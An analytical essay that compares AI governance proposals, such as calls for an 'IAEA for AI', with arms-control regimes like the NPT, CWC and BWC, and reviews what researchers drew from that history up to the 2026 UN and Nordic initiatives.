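# What AI Governance Proposals Took from Arms Control, What They Missed and What They Added

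## How arms-control treaties work and what AI proposals borrow from them

In arms control, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons and usually let others check that they have done so. People who draft rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use much of its vocabulary, including "verification" and "red lines". Some call for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Critics say AI governance proposals use these terms without drawing on the experience of arms control.

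The comparison reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the IAEA before the US Senate as a precedent for regulating AI. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, warns in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that simple analogies of this sort understate the complexity of global governance. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) argues that such proposals must account for the practical difficulties that the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart have faced.

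Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. Negotiators bargain over how much confidence they need. Nonproliferation means keeping a weapon from spreading to more states or groups, whereas disarmament means that those who already have the weapon give it up. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, like a reactor that makes both electricity and plutonium. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026), drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains that restraint by treaty is harder when outsiders cannot easily tell military use from civilian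 use, and harder still when the technology is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy.

### The parts of a regime

A regime is a treaty together with the institutions and habits that grow up around it. It starts from a prohibition or a limit. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) undertake not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members undertake not to make or acquire them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) ban the weapons for every member. Their prohibitions depend on the purpose of an activity, so they also cover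 agents that nobody has invented yet. American and Russian negotiators instead set numerical limits on warheads and missiles.

Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so most regimes begin with members declaring what they have. A state that joins the CWC must submit its declarations within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in their peaceful nuclear activities. This accounting requires an inventory of the material. BWC members submit annual reports under an arrangement they added later, outside the treaty's text.

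The next step is to verify the declarations. The IAEA checks them for correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if the material a state has listed is there in the stated amounts, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Completeness is much harder to establish because inspectors have to look for sites the state has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows both terms in its survey of verification methods for AI.

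*Article VIII* of the CWC forbids the OPCW's inspectors to take instructions from any government. It also requires the organisation to carry out its checks in the least intrusive way that is still effective, and to request only the information it needs. Besides the routine visits, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* says these can happen "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal, and Wasil puts the notice at twelve hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, citing a source from 2021, reports that no member had ever used the procedure. The BWC has no inspectors. States spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have provided them, but abandoned it in 2001.

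Under the CWC, two bodies decide what the inspectors' findings amount to. The first is the Conference, which meets every year and gives each member one vote. If members cannot agree on a matter of substance, the chairman delays the vote for 24 hours and seeks consensus. If that fails, the decision can pass with two-thirds of those present and voting. The second is the 41-member Executive Council, which supervises compliance between sessions. Its seats follow regional quotas, and 16 of them go, as a rule, to the states with the most important chemical industries in their regions. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide matters of substance, though in practice it has generally been guided by consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*.

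The NPT has no organisation of its own. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, makes judgements about safeguards, while the treaty's members meet at review conferences and seek consensus on a final document. They failed to reach consensus in 2026, as Shaw and colleagues report, and negotiators had by then removed all language on AI from the draft. Amending the treaty is harder still, because it requires a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA Board at the time.

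When a breach is found, the response escalates in steps. Under Article VIII of the CWC, the Executive Council consults the state concerned and asks it to fix the problem within a set time. It can then inform all members, bring the case to the Conference or recommend measures, and in grave and urgent cases it goes to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Wasil writes that the OPCW can also remove a member, but Article VIII does not allow this. The IAEA cannot punish states and also reports to the Security Council. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, members can ask the Security Council to investigate and must cooperate if it does. All three processes therefore lead to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. An NPT member may also leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme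 interests.

Finally, arms-control treaties offer states benefits in return for restraint. Article IV of the NPT protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members may supply nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply, which ties the benefit to inspections. The BWC has a similar clause on peaceful exchange and promises help to any member endangered by a violation. The CWC provides for cooperation in civilian chemistry and for stocks of emergency aid.

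| Regime | What it limits | Who checks | How decisions come about | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT with the IAEA | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | IAEA inspectors, in states without the weapons | IAEA Board on safeguards; consensus at review conferences | Civilian nuclear technology; a promise of disarmament talks |
| CWC with the OPCW | All chemical weapons | OPCW inspectors | Consensus first, then a two-thirds vote | Cooperation in chemistry; aid against attack |
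| BWC | All biological and toxin weapons | No inspectorate | Consensus at review conferences | Exchange of materials and knowledge; aid after a violation |
| US-Russian treaties (New START, until 2026) | Numbers of strategic warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Each side checks the other | Agreement between the two governments | Predictability about the other's arsenal |

### The expiry of New START

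New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It came into force in 2011, and the two governments extended it once, in 2021, for five years. Each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in service, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

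Verification stopped well before the treaty's limits expired. On-site inspections lapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and by 2023 Russia had also halted the required data exchanges, though both governments said they still observed the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty by suspending verification, but never of exceeding the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator, called predictability the treaty's "whole value" and pointed out that US intelligence could tell from its own sources whether Russia was complying, according to *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, a news report on the website of the American radio station WHEE.

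No successor is in sight. President Putin offered a one-year extension in September 2025, but his aide said he never received a formal answer. President Trump wants China included in any new agreement. China refuses, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller. Fakti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site, reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

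### AI terms, and what an inspector could measure

An AI model of the kind now in wide use is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. These are set by training, in which software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of fragments, the weights hold what the model has learned, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to turn a user's input into an output without changing them.

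Both steps take compute, the work that computer chips do. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb for the main phase of training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of text fragments. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text comes out at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand advanced chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 17 days for it. (FLOP measures a total, as kilowatt-hours do for electricity; the speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second.) Running the same model takes roughly two operations per weight for each fragment it reads or writes, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. That is next to nothing beside the training run, though it adds up over millions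 of users.

The finished weights are stored in a file. At two bytes per weight, the example model's file is 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies it can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so the set of frontier models changes with every major release. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could also have dangerous capabilities.

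Uranium, pathogens, chips and software differ in how easily inspectors can track them. Bomb-grade uranium takes an industrial plant to produce, can be weighed, and gives off radiation that instruments can detect at close range. It is also scarce, which makes it possible to control who acquires it, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Many pathogens occur in nature, and a sample too small to see can grow into a large stock in days, in equipment that vaccine makers also own. Chips can be counted, and the most advanced come through a narrow supply chain: NVIDIA dominates their design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from a single supplier, ASML. But chips are small enough to smuggle, and AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling into China. Software has no weight, and a thief can copy it and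 leave the original in place. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms-control verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that no comparable test can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it occurs, even if inspectors have full access to the model.

### What the proposals borrow

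AI proposals mostly borrow inspection and the control of inputs. In some versions of an "IAEA for AI", as Wasil describes them, the agency would monitor advanced chips and verify that their owners use them for safe purposes, much as the IAEA keeps track of uranium. In other versions, it would also set safety standards, run an emergency centre and distribute the benefits of AI. Some proposals copy the bargain as well. Hatz's review covers "Chips for Peace", a plan that the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly and jointly restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that don't join.

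Some proposals include an outright ban. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI Safety Institute, suggested an "island", a highly secure joint international laboratory that would do all research on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Everyone else would have to abstain. Wasil notes that such a ban would need verification that could detect unauthorised projects. The idea of a single international owner is older than any of the treaties in the table. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the concept for emerging technologies in 2024.

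Some AI strategists borrow from nuclear deterrence rather than arms control. Hendrycks and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, adapt mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power attacks because both would perish. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each great power holds back from a bid for superintelligence because its rivals could attack the data centres it would need. This involves no treaty, declarations or inspectors.

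## What AI governance researchers knew of arms-control history

Publications offer partial evidence of whether AI governance researchers ignored arms control. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, looked for works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and found 43 that met her criteria. The earliest she discusses dates from 2015, eight years before Altman cited the IAEA in the Senate.

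### Forty-three works on the nuclear comparison

Hatz searched, in English only, two large indexes of academic journals, a server for preprints (papers posted before peer review) and the open web. She paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "IAEA", "nonproliferation", "atoms for peace" and "arms control", then checked the reference lists of the works she had chosen. She chose works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, in which she includes Cold War rivalry as well as nuclear technology and treaties. She excluded works that did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

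She sorts the 43 by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country.

Some researchers looked at the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret, and found that his success was limited or ambiguous at best. Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies got past even the security at Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. He concluded that an AI developer can't count on a long lead over its rivals and shouldn't put off its safety research until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote a history of the Baruch Plan.

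Researchers on strategy study how states behave when a technology could upset the balance of power. Stafford and colleagues built a model of a technology race that combines features of nuclear arms races and patent races. In it, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The race is especially dangerous when the rivals are closely matched. Jeffrey Ding studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies risked exposing each side's sensitive information, so it required close technical cooperation and considerable trust. Ding applies this to proposals for an AI version of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Boudreaux and colleagues examine why the NPT succeeded after the Baruch Plan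 had failed. Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, but by the time of the NPT each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

The IAEA dominates the work on international institutions. Hatz cites ten works that discuss it as a model, and reports that most such analyses also stress its limits. The agency has had trouble with enforcement, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and AI develops faster than institutions respond. Private companies also play a much larger part in AI than in nuclear technology, and no AI event has alarmed governments as the bombing of Hiroshima did. Many authors therefore combine functions from several bodies instead of copying one. Hickey looked instead at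 the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles, and concluded that future inspectors will need technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones.

Proposals for domestic regulation take their precedents from nuclear power. Under an approach its advocates call affirmative safety, developers would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below a preset threshold. Trout examines nuclear liability law, which often holds the plant's operator liable, caps the amount owed, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. These ideas and the wartime histories are useful, but they have little to do with treaties. The figure of 43 therefore overstates how many authors had studied arms control itself.

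Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states, and lets them learn from approaches that failed. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed international ownership of atomic energy. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology and that much of it is software. Hatz answers that researchers still learn something by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

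That is a fair answer, but if we can learn from both the similarities and the differences, almost no finding could count against the comparison. Its value then depends on whether the authors get the history right. Hatz set out to map their conclusions, not to check their accounts of the past.

Her review also cannot show how widely researchers knew this history, because she counted works that engage with the nuclear record but gives no figure for those that do not. She excluded papers that use the comparison superficially, which are the ones critics complain about most.

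### Biological weapons in the AI literature

The review's search terms included none for biological or chemical weapons. The review mentions the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in passing, in a list with the Chemical Weapons Convention and two nuclear treaties, next to citations of five works. It therefore provides little evidence of how well AI researchers knew the BWC's history.

Baker (2023) left the Biological Weapons Convention out of *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* because the paper is about how verification works, and the convention doesn't require any. Nuclear arms control offered more than a dozen agreements that do, with over fifty years of practice. In a footnote, Baker counts only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War with verification requirements: the Chemical Weapons Convention and the now-abandoned treaty on conventional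 forces in Europe.

This choice suits Baker's question of whether the use of AI chips can be verified, which Baker answers with qualified optimism. But it means that a reader who relied on this study alone would not learn that states can negotiate over inspections for six years and end up with none. Baker does cover inspections that failed, including the IAEA's early inability to find undeclared sites, but openly places other reasons why negotiations might fail outside the study's scope. The paper also contains evidence for the critics, since Baker could find no earlier research, as of 2023, that looked closely at the verification side of the nuclear analogy.

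In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the BWC with the IAEA, the OPCW, the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. They examined each one's purpose and powers, who made its decisions, and what happened when a member broke the rules.

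Wasil and colleagues' main evidence on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which ran in secret from 1973 to 1991 although the Soviet Union had joined the convention. It employed over 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it prepared for launch on intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned its scale from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. BWC members had introduced annual reports on laboratories, biodefence work, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants in 1987, while the programme was running. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the convention failed to detect the programme because it had no robust verification and depended on states to report on themselves. They argue that AI agreements will need strong verification, and they suggest inspections and continuous monitoring.

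The contrast they draw between the BWC and inspected treaties is less clear than it looks, because outsiders made the discovery in both cases. By their own account, an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors established the breach afterwards. Inspections did provide a way to follow up the tip, which the BWC could not offer.

Their account of the failed protocol is also unreliable in places. They attribute it to VEREX, a group of experts that states set up in 1991 to examine possible verification measures, but the draft that Washington rejected in 2001 came out of later negotiations among member states, which began in 1995. They also give two different reasons for the rejection. In the case study, the American ambassador objects that a state could still conceal significant work in facilities it had no duty to declare. In the lessons, they say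 the concern was protecting proprietary information. Washington could have held both concerns, but the first is a reason for stronger inspections and the second for less revealing ones. Anyone designing inspections for AI would need to know how much each mattered.

Wasil and colleagues learn more about decision rules from Wassenaar than from the BWC. Wassenaar members update their control lists by consensus. Russia has obstructed updates, so other members have had to impose export controls outside the arrangement. They cannot expel Russia either, because Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure and every decision must be unanimous.

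Outside academic publishing, an online forum post, *Lessons for AI governance*, also explored parallels with the Biological Weapons Convention. One commenter, who was writing a doctoral thesis on what nuclear, biological and cyber arms control could teach about AI, wanted to see more such work. The commenter thought the danger of "lock-in" was crucial, because a regime takes shape at certain moments and is very hard to change afterwards.

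### Executives, researchers and the precedents they chose

The best-known appeal to the IAEA came from OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, company president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, they wanted it to cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The proposal specified these powers but did not explain how states would come to grant them.

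Executives and companies make such statements to shape public debate, so the statements are poor evidence of what researchers knew. In the same year, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions in far more detail. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. One institution would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. As precedents, the paper cites the IAEA, the UN's civil aviation organisation and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Another would spread access to advanced AI, and its precedents include the IAEA's fuel bank and the international atomic authority that states discussed after 1945. The other two would build scientific consensus on AI and pool safety research. The paper warns that adequate monitoring across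 major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult, and asks what would persuade states to join.

Companies have since been more explicit about the need for agreement. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown or pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this a proposal for "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

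The table lists the precedents that seven documents use. The documents were chosen for their prominence or their use of history and are not a representative sample of the field. The entries for O'Keefe, Emery-Xu and Hendrycks follow Hatz's account.

| Document | Precedents from arms control and nuclear history | What the authors take from them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | IAEA | An authority with powers to inspect, audit and restrict |
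| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | IAEA and its fuel bank; the post-war plan for an atomic authority | Models for setting standards and for sharing access |
| Baker, 2023 | NPT and IAEA safeguards; US-Soviet and US-Russian limits; nuclear test bans | A test of whether states could verify rules on AI training |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | IAEA; START treaties; OPCW; Wassenaar; BWC, with its annual reports and failed protocol | Lessons on verification, voting, secrecy, incentives and enforcement |
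| O'Keefe, 2024 | "Atoms for Peace" | A bargain: regulation at home, shared benefits, restricted inputs |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, 2024 | Post-war plans for international control; NPT | Limited spread of advanced AI, with rules on use and shared benefits |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Nuclear deterrence; nonproliferation | Threats against rival AI projects; controls on chips and model weights |

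All seven draw on nuclear history, but only Wasil and colleagues make a case study of the BWC. The focus on nuclear history matters because the IAEA is among the strongest examples of oversight in the treaty record, and a researcher who starts there can easily come to think that inspectors are a normal feature of arms control. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the institute at Uppsala where Hatz works, analysed 128 arms-control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 and distinguished four levels of oversight, the highest being independent verification like the IAEA's. The treaties provide no oversight for 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate.

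### The older literature on military AI

Research on frontier models is related to work on military AI, which concerns the weapons and battlefield uses that states should restrict. Matthijs Maas's 2019 article, one of the works in Hatz's review, compares military AI with nuclear weapons. He argues that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can get arms control started. He also concludes, less hopefully, that many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents because of their complexity, so a promise of "meaningful human control" is not enough.

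A study by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) covers attempts to restrict many kinds of weapons, not only nuclear ones, from ancient prohibitions to modern agreements, including attempts that failed. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but they see room to prohibit or regulate specific uses. According to Hatz, researchers doing this kind of work look for limits that both sides would want and could verify.

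*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses a trade-off in monitoring that Vaynman and Andrew Coe had described. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may reveal the rival's weaknesses, which it could exploit in an arms race or a war.

The literature on military AI also discussed confidence-building measures early. Hatz cites Geist's 2016 work and Maas's article among those that turn to norms, transparency and confidence-building where formal verification proves impractical. So at least some of the history that critics find missing from frontier AI proposals was in print before most of those proposals appeared. That history does not automatically apply to frontier AI, because a rule on autonomous weapons concerns what armed forces do with a system, whereas much of the frontier work would restrict how companies build one.

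### Three views of the charge

Some critics say the history went unused. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) starts from Anthropic's advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. Sofi reads it as a sign that AI companies are building their own arrangements even though arms-control regimes already exist. His complaint is more about accountability than knowledge. Hiring a chemical weapons specialist gives a company some of the expertise it lacked, but does not make it answerable to the OPCW. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings about AI from the 1963 test-ban talks.

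The written record suggests that researchers studied arms-control history selectively. They knew the IAEA well, including its weaknesses. They also knew that states left outside a privileged group resent it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, a criticism others had long made of the nuclear regime. Boudreaux and colleagues caution that rivals will not accept a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Researchers paid much less attention to biological weapons and to how treaty bodies reach decisions.

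Hatz also finds that researchers' choice of precedent shifted over time. Early studies often concentrated on the 1940s, when nobody knew what nuclear technology would bring, while more recent ones often turn to the IAEA, the NPT and particular treaties. She suspects that the rapid development of AI explains the shift, and warns that the most relevant comparison might change before researchers have finished studying the previous one. That would explain some of the gaps without any neglect by researchers.

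A third group thinks arms control is a poor guide to AI, however well one knows it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They point out that the United States, China and others are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. The critics whom Hatz answers think the technologies differ too much for the comparison to help, partly because AI is digital and hard to detect.

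Their objection is strong for model weights, which anyone who has them can copy. It is weaker for chips, which is one reason so much of the research has turned to hardware. Sastry and colleagues take the general idea of controlling a scarce input from nuclear nonproliferation, but they concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Much of the disagreement with these critics is therefore about how much controlling chips would achieve, and knowing more treaty history will not resolve it.

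### What arms-control specialists now contribute

Arms-control specialists have also begun to write about frontier AI. In July 2026, Shaw and colleagues published an article in *Arms Control Today*, the journal of the Arms Control Association in Washington. They treat the leading AI laboratories as powers in their own right, able to change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. Shaw and colleagues argue that a laboratory's decision on whether and how to release a model can directly affect the danger from nuclear, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. They want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit what anyone can do later.

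Most of the treaties that AI researchers have studied, including the NPT, the CWC and the BWC, place obligations on states, which then regulate their own companies. Shaw and colleagues want to involve companies directly, and before a dangerous capability exists.

*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a conference at Asilomar, California, on 8 and 9 April 2026, where more than 100 experts from universities, government, civil society and the AI industry discussed nuclear and biological risks. The article cites Anthropic's announcement, the day before the conference opened, that the company was restricting access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown security vulnerabilities.

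*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles that the conference's secretariat adopted after the discussions. One bars AI systems from initiating or authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Another gives developers a duty to assess new capabilities before release and to support stronger oversight as the risks grow. A third calls for confidence-building measures and "behavioral arms control", which restricts what states do with a technology rather than how much of it they own. The principles also name both the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as frameworks for international cooperation.

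Berke and colleagues also ask that any measure restricting access to dangerous capabilities come with efforts to reduce the incentives to acquire them. Much of the work on chip controls starts from the supply of a dangerous technology. Nonproliferation specialists have long had to ask why a government wants the weapon as well, since a determined state may find another way to get it.

The principles, though, are of limited practical help to someone drafting an AI treaty. They include no inspectorate, voting rule or penalty. Their passage on verification covers using AI to monitor nuclear and biological activities, with safeguards for privacy and human accountability, but not how to verify limits on AI itself. Berke and colleagues present the principles as a first statement, open to refinement, and do not say who would decide whether a developer had failed in its duties.

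## An "IAEA for AI" and how the IAEA gained its inspectors

The principles on nuclear and biological security from the April 2026 Asilomar conference included no inspectorate. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, in which a group of governments called for an international body that could help verify rules on AI (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI in July 2023, according to the UN's transcript of a later speech in which he recalled doing so.

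### What the proposals ask for

OpenAI's 2023 post would give an agency the broadest powers, including inspections, audits and limits on deployment. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever expected companies to start by voluntarily following some of the rules such an agency might later impose. Individual countries could then make those rules compulsory. The agency would focus on risks to humanity's survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to national governments. The post does not discuss who would join, how members would vote or who would pay.

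The Norwegian-Finnish call is more cautious about creating an agency and more specific about what companies should do. Under the call, developers should test their models before release, following transparent safety protocols, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

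The call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. Stubb said he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the plan merely because the UN was in charge. Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take it up because they are smaller and more focused. Both remarks appear in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico.

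Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from the same month, was given a nuclear label but makes quite different proposals. It presents an American and a Chinese view of how the two countries could limit the use of AI in national security. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to prohibit AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

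The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* uses "safeguards" in its everyday sense, not the IAEA's. The two governments could take all the proposed steps without an agency or inspectors. The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline only works if both sides answer it, and The Straits Times notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

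On 23 September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the UN Security Council. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that governments accountable to their people should shape them. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, he recalled that rival countries had come together before when faced with a powerful new technology. News reports of the speech mention no agency, although Altman had cited the IAEA to the Senate three years earlier.

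Amodei was more specific, suggesting that countries start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to evaluate frontier models and verify states' commitments, common testing standards, and a system for notifying countries of serious incidents, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. Nothing on his list is an enforcement power, although the article's headline has the companies calling on the UN to enforce safeguards. The strongest request came from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. He called for the licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

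The table compares the proposals, using press accounts for the two speeches and for the ideas of Sisson and Jiang.

| Proposal | Functions named | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Inspections, audits, tests against safety standards, limits on deployment | Membership, voting, budget, inspectors' legal right of entry |
| Norwegian-Finnish call, 2026 | Standards, verification, meetings of states when systems cross thresholds | The thresholds, voting, budget, right of entry; membership, beyond an appeal to UN members |
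| Sisson and Jiang, 2026 | Red lines around nuclear systems, human control, a hotline | How either side would check the other |
| Amodei, Security Council, 2026 | Narrow bans, evaluation and verification, testing standards, incident notices | Who would verify, voting, budget, right of entry |
| Altman, Security Council, 2026 | International cooperation, decisions by accountable governments | The form of any institution, and all its powers |

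The Council's members disagreed about whether there should be a global institution. France's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue must be between governments and rest on consensus, according to a report by China's state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council to concentrate on sharing good practice, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

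dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation but criticised major powers that try to keep their technological lead through monopoly.

None of the proposals explains what would give an inspector the right to enter a laboratory or data centre without the owner's consent. The IAEA took forty years to gain a limited version of that right, and an earlier attempt to create a much stronger body had failed.

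### The Baruch Plan

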